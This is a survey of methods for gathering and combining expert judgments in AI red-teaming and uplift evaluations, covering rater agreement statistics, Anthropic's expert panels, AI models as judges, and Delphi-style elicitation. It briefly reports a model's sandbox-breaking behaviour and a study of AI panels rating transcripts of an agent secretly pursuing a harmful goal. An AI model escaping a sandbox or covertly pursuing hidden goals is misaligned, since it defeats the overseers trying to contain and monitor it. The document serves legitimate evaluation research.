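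A team can also learn faster than its members would alone. If one person discovers that the system behaves oddly when it handles long documents, four others can start testing long documents the same afternoon. This helps if long documents expose many flaws, but if they expose only two, the team has stopped searching the rest of the system for little gain.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to red-team the same AI system alone or in teams, with equal time, and then counted the distinct failures they found. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. They found that exercises differ in thirteen ways, including whether people work at the same time or separately, but their experiment did not vary this. *Organization Matters* (2025) says that researchers have not fully examined how red teamers, experts in other fields, users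 and automated tools work together.

Until someone runs that comparison, evidence from the older fields supports a mixed arrangement. Red teamers would first search alone, with different instructions, and hand in their lists of failures and their unfinished attempts. The organiser would count the overlap before anyone saw another person's work, then form small teams to pursue the attempts that had stalled for lack of a particular skill. Some people would also need to continue alone in the second round, for the same number of hours. Otherwise, the organiser could mistake the benefit of a second look for the benefit of teamwork, as happened with inspection meetings.

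## How do AI developers collect and report separate expert ratings?

After red teamers submit their results, someone has to decide which conversations show a real failure and how serious each failure is. If several people score the same conversation separately, the developer can measure how much they agree before they influence each other. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published such measurements, but the reports Anthropic issues with its newest models contain much less of this information.

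### Fleiss's kappa

The plain percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. Two raters who each call 90% of conversations harmless without reading them will agree about 82% of the time. Fleiss's kappa allows for this by comparing the agreement between raters with what chance would produce:

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over all the items. C is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would match. It equals the sum of the squares of each category's share of the ratings.

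Suppose four people judge whether six attacks on a chatbot succeeded.

| Attack | Raters who say it succeeded | Raters who say it failed | Pairs who agree, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The raters agree in 24 of the 36 pairs, so P is 0.67. Half of the ratings are "succeeded", so C is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.33. Kappa would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With four raters, it can't fall below −0.33.

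Every attack in the table has a clear majority, even with a kappa of 0.33. At that level of agreement, one rater's verdict is a weak guide to another's, but the average of several raters can still be fairly stable. If the raters are interchangeable and their disagreements are random, the averages of two separate panels of n people correlate at about n × kappa / (1 + (n − 1) × kappa). With a kappa of 0.33, that is 0.67 for panels of four and 0.86 for panels of twelve.

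Kappa can also look alarmingly low when failures are rare, so readers need the raw agreement rate as well. Suppose four raters all call 90 of 100 conversations harmless, and a single rater objects to each of the other ten. Then 95% of the pairs of ratings agree, but kappa is slightly below zero because no two raters flagged the same conversation.

### Low agreement in 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, measured agreement between raters in tests of early Anthropic models. In the study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say harmful things and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale.

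Fleiss's kappa for the four raters (the attacker and the three reviewers) was 0.32. Part of the disagreement was about degree, and this measure treats a 3 and a 4 as being as different as a 0 and a 4. When the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and lower ratings as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. When they also left out the attacker's rating, it reached 0.55.

Attackers know what they were trying to achieve and may want to believe they succeeded, so it isn't surprising that agreement was higher among the three reviewers alone. But the reviewers may not have judged entirely independently. Anthropic gave them a shared Slack channel, where they could ask questions and discuss examples with each other and the research staff. People who read disturbing material all day need support, so the company had a good reason to provide the channel, but it may have raised the reviewers' agreement by giving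 them a common standard.

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately did not define "harmful". They also doubted whether some crowdworkers knew enough to tell whether, for example, instructions for building a bomb were dangerous. Low agreement under these conditions is weak evidence about how much specialists with a detailed scoring guide would agree.

### Written reasons and a third opinion

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind procedure that makes more use of disagreement. The 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model, each aimed at making it break one rule of a content policy. Two annotators then rated whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and gave their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both sets of reasons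 before giving their own rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings.

The third rating is not a separate judgment, because the arbitrator has read the other two annotators' arguments. The first two ratings remain in the data, so anyone can still see how the annotators differed before arbitration. If two annotators choose the two middle options, they disagree about whether the model broke the rule, but nobody arbitrates because their ratings are only one point apart.

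The researchers matched annotators to the subject. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, and people rated attacks on their own demographic group. People from outside the group also rated some of those attacks for comparison. Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

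Members of the targeted group seemed to object more often to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something hateful and the model failed to challenge it.

Agreement was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale. This measure is related to kappa and can give partial credit for near misses. The written reasons showed that some raters had interpreted the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments carefully, but they did not test whether arbitration gave better labels than averaging.

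### When nobody has said what counts as harm

Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or let the scoring software determine what counted as harm.

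Researchers gave the same 1,040 chatbot responses to eight commonly used automated evaluators, and one of the researchers also labelled every response by hand. Overall agreement among the evaluators was very high, with all eight judging 918 responses harmless and 10 harmful. But they split over the remaining 112, which included most of the responses that the researcher had labelled as harmful (39 of 48).

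The choice of evaluator could change which of two models looked safer. One evaluator found successful attacks in 3.5% of an older model's responses and 7.7% of a newer model's. Another found 4.4% and 1.9%, although that difference may have been due to chance. The rates based on human labels were nearly the same, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

Some evaluators had made mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs. Others applied different criteria. One counted every response without a refusal as a success, while others looked for text that could plausibly do harm. Wan and colleagues tested software and a single human, so their results don't show how often experts differ in this way, but they could. Suppose a model confidently explains how to make a poison, but the recipe wouldn't work. One expert may record a failure of the safeguards because the model complied, and another may record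 no harm because the product is useless. Averaging their scores would not show whether the model complied or whether its answer could do harm.

Anthropic's uplift scale, whose lowest score refers to a simple web search, could be misunderstood in a similar way. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. An expert who instead compares the model with a 2026 search engine, which may return answers written by AI, could give the same help a lower score.

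### Expert panels in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Expert ratings have become more important in these reports as other tests have become too easy for the models. In its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgments because the model had reached the top of many of its objectively scored tests. The table shows what the company published about its red teamers' uplift ratings for three models.

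| Model | Experts | Uplift ratings, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | More than a dozen; two experts on chemical weapons | Median of 2; two biology experts gave 3; nobody gave 4 |
| Mythos 5 | Number not given with the results | Described in words |
| Mythos 5.1 | Three chemistry experts; number of biology experts not stated | Every rating plotted; biology median of 2; chemistry ratings of 3, 3 and 0 |

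The plot for Mythos 5.1 is the most informative of these because it shows readers the spread of ratings. Verbal summaries are less clear. For example, Anthropic reported that two biology experts had rated Mythos 5 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better, which means a 3 or a 4 on the uplift scale. Yet in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that no expert had yet given any model the top rating. Readers can't tell from these statements what scores the two biologists gave.

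None of the three red-teaming accounts makes clear whether the experts conferred before scoring. RAND described its adjudication much more clearly, specifying when the experts scored privately and when they met. Anthropic wrote that evaluators of Mythos Preview had "independently converged" on a finding, which may have meant that they never spoke to each other, or only that nobody had prompted them.

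Kappa requires several people to rate the same thing. Each expert scored a scenario that he or she had developed with the model, so nobody could calculate a kappa from their ratings, even if the experts worked alone. The arrangement also relies on the attacker's own rating, the kind that agreed least with the others in 2022.

Anthropic's trials with non-specialists are better suited to measuring agreement. For Mythos Preview, ten biologists with no background in weapons each spent up to 16 hours writing a plan with the model's help, and several outside experts graded the plans independently. Anthropic reported the graders' overall verdict that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, but it did not report how closely they agreed.

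Knowing how closely the graders agreed could change how a reader interprets one result for Mythos 5.1. Five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models on a plan to protect crops from an imaginary pathogen. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and Anthropic concluded that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. That may be right, but graders who apply very different standards would also struggle to tell good plans from bad ones. Anthropic's explanation would be much more convincing if the graders had agreed closely about which plans were best.

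Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the underlying model before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals, with 16 participants each. Graders estimated that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The figure of 16 counts the participants whose work the experts graded, so it doesn't show how reliable the grades were.

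Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But he complained that such decisions come down to "vibes", and asked what score would have changed the decision.

### Three chemists

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would treat a median uplift rating of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model had reached the lower threshold. It would treat a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as the sign for the higher threshold.

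If Anthropic applied the second rule to chemistry alone, a small panel would often miss a danger that a larger one would probably report. Anthropic had two chemical weapons experts for Mythos Preview, so they could not have met the minimum of three. A panel of three could meet it only by unanimous vote. If 40% of all qualified chemists would give a model a 4, three chosen at random would all do so about 6% of the time. In a panel of twelve, where four would be enough, at least four would do so about 77% of the time.

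Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of the higher threshold, but objected that the decision depended too much on subjective ratings by a few people, perhaps fewer than ten in all and only three on chemical weapons. They urged Anthropic to recruit more experts and to let an outside organisation check its unpublished evidence.

The three chemists' ratings support the objection. Their average has a standard error of 1 point. With only three ratings, the usual 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 points in each direction, more than the length of the whole scale.

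### Noise or a real difference?

Averaging experts' scores makes sense when their disagreement is only noise, as when the same expert might have given a different score on another day. An organiser can test for this by having several experts rate the same items. If no expert scores consistently higher or lower than the rest, either overall or on particular types of item, most of the disagreement is probably noise.

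If one rater always scores a point lower than the others, that rater is probably reading the scale more strictly. The organiser can correct this by discussing examples, or adjust for it afterwards. But a rater who scores lower only on chemistry may know something about chemistry that the others don't.

The chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 could be such a person. Anthropic noted that users who know how to challenge the model's recommendations catch more of its errors, while others carry those errors forward. An expert who caught several errors might well consider the model useless. But the chemist may also have been less skilled at using the model. Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. Uplift therefore depends partly on the user, so two experts can give very different scores and both be right about how much the model helped them.

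When the disagreement is about values, as it may be with hate speech, an average mostly reflects who is on the panel. Suppose two of a panel's nine members belong to the group that a chatbot has insulted. If those two think the remark was hateful and the other seven don't, the panel will label it not hateful by majority vote. The developer may have good reasons to side with the seven, but it should make that choice openly, and it can't if it kept only the outcome of the vote.

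A median can hide the same kind of split. If six experts all give a 2, the median is 2, but it is also 2 if three give a 0 and three give a 4. Under the rule for Mythos Preview, only the second set of scores would be treated as a sign that the model may have reached the higher threshold. Counting the top scores was therefore better than relying on the median alone, although readers need all the scores to check how close a panel came to meeting the rule.

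### What STREAM covers

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological abilities. They refined its 28 criteria with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

For full marks on the criteria about human graders, a developer must report how many graders it used, how it recruited them, and their qualifications and affiliations. It must also state whether the graders knew whose answers they were grading, how many of them graded each answer independently, how closely they agreed, preferably with a statistic such as kappa, and how it resolved disagreements. A separate criterion asks developers to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

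These would be useful facts about an expert panel, but the first version of STREAM is for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues say that many of the criteria also matter for red teaming and uplift trials but are not sufficient for them. STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

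Even for benchmarks, STREAM doesn't require a developer to say whether it measured agreement before or after the graders talked. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample answers, three graders score each response and discuss any on which they differ. They drop the 7% of responses on which they can't reach a consensus. A kappa calculated after that process would be close to 1 however much the graders had initially disagreed.

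To judge how independent a panel of red teamers was, a reader would need a few more details:

- how many experts rated each scenario, and whether anyone rated a scenario that somebody else had produced
- whether the experts recorded their scores before any contact, including in shared chat channels or through staff who worked with all of them
- every separate score, along with any later revision
- what all the experts had in common, such as the briefing, the version of the model and the person who recruited them
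- who paid them, and which of them had rated earlier models

Experts who rate successive models can compare them directly, but their earlier scores may anchor their later ones. Some of the biologists who rated Mythos 5.1 had also rated Mythos 5, and they scored the new model the same or lower.

Developers have to withhold some details, because a full account of an attack plan could help an attacker. Under STREAM, they can show sensitive material to an independent body, which then publishes a statement about it. But a list of scores from 0 to 4, with a note of who had spoken to whom, wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

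## Can AI models serve as additional independent assessors?

Three chemists are too few for a reliable average, and qualified people are hard to recruit. Language models are always available and cost very little. *Scalable Delphi* used GPT-5.1 to simulate five experts, who repeated the malware estimates from SaferAI's workshop in five minutes for $1.69. A three-round Delphi with people typically takes three to four months.

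An organiser can keep models apart more strictly than human assessors can be kept apart. A fresh session contains only the material the organiser puts into it, so models can't confer. The organiser can also rerun a panel with one sentence of the briefing changed.

Fresh sessions guarantee procedural independence, but they can't make the models' errors unrelated. Researchers can measure those errors far more easily than people's, because they can give models thousands of questions with known answers.

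### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. In a second collection, covering 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

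Random picking is a lenient standard, since some wrong options tempt people and models alike. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models by ability and compared each one only with models of similar ability from other developers. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to arise mainly because better models miss only the hardest ones.

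*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converted such overlaps into an effective number of assessors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it was the one most of 100 human annotators had given. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

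Human experts may be no more independent than AI models. Cooke's panels also had an average correlation of 0.39, though Cooke used a different measure and very different questions. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to four to six independent ones, but this comparison favours people because the annotators' majority answer was treated as correct, even if most of them had misread the sentence.

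The most recent measurements come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five small models with freely downloadable weights had a correlation of only 0.20. Errors were almost uncorrelated between leading and small models (0.07), and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges.

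A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a better answer, because it doesn't measure how accurate each judge is. On these 400 pairs of responses, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time and that of the mixed panel 92%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the leading models were individually right only 71% of the time, their majority vote was right 68% of the time and the mixed panel's 71%. Each gap is ten pairs or fewer, so chance could explain either.

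### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model grades another's work. A model judging without an answer key relies on what it learned in training, so it tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

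Goel and colleagues had nine AI models mark the written answers of 39 others. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the same questions were multiple-choice and scored against an answer key, the smaller model got 41% right and Llama got 51%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since good models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

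In a safety assessment, an AI judge similar to the model it is assessing could miss the failures the developer most needs to find. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous advice because nothing in its training identified a certain chemical as hazardous. A second model trained on much the same text may rate the advice as harmless.

Using several different models helps reduce bias when their biases point in different directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three different models had 37% less bias than an average single judge when rating a text's sentiment, and 35% less when rating its toxicity. Larger groups reduced bias only slightly further.

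### How a simulated Delphi panel works

Estimating a risk is harder than marking an answer because there is no known correct value to check against. *Scalable Delphi* gives each of five AI panellists a persona, a short description of an expert such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Each panellist receives the same evidence and privately returns an estimate with written reasons. Another model, acting as mediator, summarises the range of estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures, without attributing them. The panellists then revise their estimates, and the researchers take the mean or median.

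The researchers tested the method against conditions that any reliable estimator should meet, including accuracy on similar quantities that have already been measured. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, hid one agent's rate and had the panel estimate it from the others. Estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed by about five percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents would have missed by 12 to 20 points.

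Estimates should also get worse without the evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the estimates no longer tracked the truth on two of the three sets. On one set, the models' errors were about three to four times larger when they had to recall scores without any context, so they had not simply memorised the results.

These results are good, but they come from a fairly easy version of the problem. Placing one AI agent among its known competitors doesn't require knowledge of how criminals behave. The accuracy tests also used a single round of separate estimates, so they can't show whether the mediator's feedback improves the estimates.

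For the real target, AI models' estimates can only be compared with people's estimates. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of Group A at SaferAI's workshop by 5.0 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. But agreement with Group A is weak evidence of accuracy, because Group B's members were equally qualified and gave much lower estimates.

### Five personas are not five assessors

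SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for the nine cybercrime risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, far more than it could ask of volunteers. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates as five different personas. It used only one round of estimates because a second had made little difference in early trials.

SaferAI compared the simulated experts with its human panel on one ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the risk model multiplies the quantities together. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated one, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

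The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the people did. SaferAI acknowledged that this could reflect a lack of diversity among the personas. The five personas have different instructions but draw on the same training.

*Scalable Delphi* found that personas made little difference to the estimates. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In a separate test on the workshop's questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's averages by only two or three points.

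Adding personas can't correct a mistake that the model leads them all to make. For example, the briefing for one ransomware question stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average, but didn't make clear which figure the experts should start from. The human panel used $550,000. Four of the five GPT-5.1 personas instead multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. Four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 personas did the same, so using a second developer's model didn't protect against this error.

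Feedback then made the Opus panel worse. The only persona that had started from $550,000 first estimated $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after the mediator's summary, explaining that it was an outlier. Its GPT-5.1 counterpart kept its figure and suggested that the others had included the chance of payment in their estimates. When the researchers reworded the question, every persona on both models started within 6% of $550,000. Being able to repeat the exercise was more useful here than the number of panellists.

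The comparison with people exposed the problem, which suggests that models may be most useful alongside human experts. Suppose eight experts are each typically off by one point and their errors correlate at 0.3. Their average is then typically off by 0.62 points. Adding one equally accurate model whose errors are unrelated to theirs reduces this to 0.56. If the organiser instead adds 20 personas of that model, each with a full vote, and the personas' errors correlate at 0.95, the average is typically off by 0.72 because the model's votes now outnumber the experts'. No study described here measured how strongly models' errors correlate with those of specialists in AI risk, so the organiser would be guessing at the benefit.

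*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) proposes another way to make models' errors less alike: giving each model different evidence before they deliberate. This deliberately creates the conditions of the hidden-profile problem, so it can work only if the models share what they alone have read.

### Should models debate or vote?

Many developers of AI systems have models debate. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and revises its own. Debate usually beats a single answer, but it uses several answers, so the proper comparison is with a vote among models that never communicate.

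In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with majority voting, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. A single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a simple majority vote 76.9%. The ranking was the same with a second small model.

They explain the result with a theory in which each model treats every answer it reads as evidence. Suppose five models each put 60% on the right answer. On average, 60% of the answers they read will be right, so their average belief after reading them is still 60%. A single debate may drift towards or away from the truth, but the expected belief doesn't change (such a process is called a martingale). By contrast, a majority of five independent votes, each with a 60% chance of being right, is right 68% of the time.

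The theory assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. To see what would happen otherwise, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any model from abandoning a right answer. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. Nobody could do this in a real assessment, but it shows how much accuracy debates lose when models persuade each other to abandon right answers.

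In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested whether different models debate more productively than copies of the same model, using 23 small and medium-sized models. Three copies debating for three rounds were right 84.4% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a vote among nine separate answers, which took the same number of responses. Teams of different models were about one percentage point less accurate when they debated than when they voted. Giving debaters personas lowered their accuracy. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

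Other studies of judging had similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), the panel was 0.69% to 3.29% less accurate after every debate than its strongest member was alone. The best voting panel gained only 0.06%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three-model panels that had to reach a consensus were significantly less accurate than those that voted.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* provides the best evidence for discussion. It tested small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in groups of three in a chat room. When the models estimated the number of discs in a jar, the answer they agreed on had a squared error (on a logarithmic scale) 16% lower than the average of their first estimates. Seeing each other's estimates without talking helped less, and groups of copies of the same model gained nothing.

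The same groups also rated how suspicious an AI agent's actions were. On 25 records of an agent secretly pursuing a harmful goal, the ratings they agreed on after discussion were more accurate than the average of their separate ratings. They don't seem to have improved just by becoming more suspicious of everything, because on 25 harmless records the highest average suspicion was 2.7 out of 10 before discussion and 2.8 after.

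The type of answer may explain part of the conflict. Most of the studies that favour voting used questions with a few fixed options, where a majority vote can discard a minority's mistake. The chat-room study used numbers and ratings, where a wild estimate distorts an average but discussion can correct it. Taking the median of the separate answers might have achieved some of the same benefit. Another difference is that Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of responses, while the chat-room groups exchanged up to ten rounds of messages on top of their separate answers. The chat-room study is the closer match for uplift ratings and probabilities, but it involved only one trio of models.

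### When human experts consult the same model

A panel can depend on one model even if every member is human. Suppose eight experts score a system without seeing each other's scores, and each asks the same chatbot for help. The organiser records eight separate judgments, but they all contain some of the chatbot's error.

When experts consult the same chatbot, each expert's assessment can improve while the panel's average gets worse, as can happen when a panel follows one well-informed colleague. Suppose eight experts and the chatbot are all typically off by one point, with unrelated errors, and each expert moves halfway towards the chatbot's answer. Each expert's typical error falls to 0.71 points, but the typical error of their average rises from 0.35 to 0.53.

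Kim and colleagues simulated a related problem in hiring. Twenty employers each invited the top quarter of applicants for the same job to interview. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no invitations. When each employer relied on a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the models' shared rejections include sound judgments as well as errors. The models also made the decisions themselves in the simulation, whereas an expert can notice a chatbot's mistake and overrule it.

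How often experts accept a chatbot's error will depend on whether they know the subject well enough to catch it. The risk is greatest on steps outside the panel members' own fields, where they most want help. It is higher still if the chatbot is the system being assessed or a closely related model, because when an expert asks whether the system's instructions would work, the chatbot may repeat the mistake in them and appear to confirm that they would.

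## How should a panel's judgments be collected and combined?

A panel's organiser has to decide what each expert sees before answering and how to combine the answers into one. Four established procedures differ on both points, but in all of them the experts first answer alone.

### Delphi

Experts on a Delphi panel don't have to meet. The organiser sends them all the same questionnaire, and only the organiser knows who gave which answer. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range, and they answer again. After a few rounds, the organiser reports a statistic such as the median of the final round's answers.

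Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the Delphi method as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers usually moved closer together with each round. How much experts can learn from each other depends on the summary they receive between rounds. If it contains only numbers, an expert can learn whether her estimate is unusual, but not what the others know that she doesn't.

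### The nominal group technique

People using the nominal group technique talk to each other, unlike the nominal groups in brainstorming experiments. According to *Ideometrics*, three American management scholars introduced the technique around 1970, partly to stop outspoken people from dominating meetings.

*How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* describes four stages. Participants first spend up to twenty minutes privately writing down ideas. The facilitator then goes round the room, taking one idea from each person at a time and writing it word for word on a board, with no discussion, until nobody has anything to add. Next, the group clarifies what the ideas mean. Finally, everyone ranks or rates them. The article recommends at most seven participants.

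Everyone in the room therefore learns who proposed what. *Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials*, a study on medicines for older people, reduced this problem by giving participants codes, showing their written answers on a screen without names and collecting anonymous votes.

The technique is better suited to choosing items from a list than to estimating numbers. A panel can vote on which five risks to examine first, but a vote can't establish whether the chance of an attack is 3% or 6%. Forecasters have also used the technique, but *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites several studies that found it less accurate and less reliable than Delphi.

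### The IDEA protocol

IDEA adds a group discussion to Delphi's private rounds. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise organisers to start with a group call that explains the questions. Participants may then consult anyone except each other until all have submitted their first estimates. The guide also recommends withholding background data until then, because experts may anchor on its numbers.

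To estimate a quantity, each expert privately answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from anchoring on their best estimate. Experts choose different confidence levels, so the organiser rescales their ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best estimate is that 10 of 100 criminal groups would succeed at a task, and she is 60% confident that the number lies between 4 and 25. To convert this to an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from 10 to each end by 80/60, which gives 2 to 30.

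Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question when they ask for the probability of a one-off event, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability. Murray and colleagues keep it in their questions about AI-assisted crime, which makes sense if experts think of the probability as the share of many similar groups that would succeed. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend wording questions as such frequencies wherever possible.

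The organiser then sends everyone a graph of all the estimates, labelled with codenames, along with the experts' comments. A facilitator leads a discussion by asking, for example, what could make the true number very high. The discussion is meant to clarify the wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the lowest, best and highest values separately.

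In one of the guide's examples, experts estimated the density of a starfish species on an Australian reef. All but one first put it at 0.5 or less, but the other gave such a high figure that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. However, the organiser could have avoided most of the error without any discussion by using the median of the first estimates, which was no higher than 0.5.

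### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts usually don't see each other's answers. They answer the questions that matter to the organiser and about 10 to 15 calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

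The organiser gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how well the expert's stated chances match what happened. On 20 calibration questions, a perfect match is one true value below the expert's low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high, and one above the high. The score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were right would do at least this badly by luck. If the counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, the score is about 0.62. If they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, half the true values lie outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them, and the score is about 0.0001.

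The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. Halving their width roughly doubles the score, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, however narrow their ranges.

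Neither score directly rewards being close to the truth. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that an expert whose middle figure was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could fail the accuracy test. The scoring rule treats an exact match as if the true value fell just below the middle figure, so the expert would seem to have guessed too high on all nine.

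### Do performance weights help?

Experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three quarters of them failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. To check whether luck could explain the differences between experts, they shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 studies, when luck alone would have produced that result in two or three.

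Cooke and colleagues then set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of the two scores in 42 of the 49 studies, because they produced narrower ranges. Equal weights did slightly better on statistical accuracy alone, averaging 0.54 against 0.43, so an official who needs a dependable upper limit on a risk might reasonably prefer equal weights.

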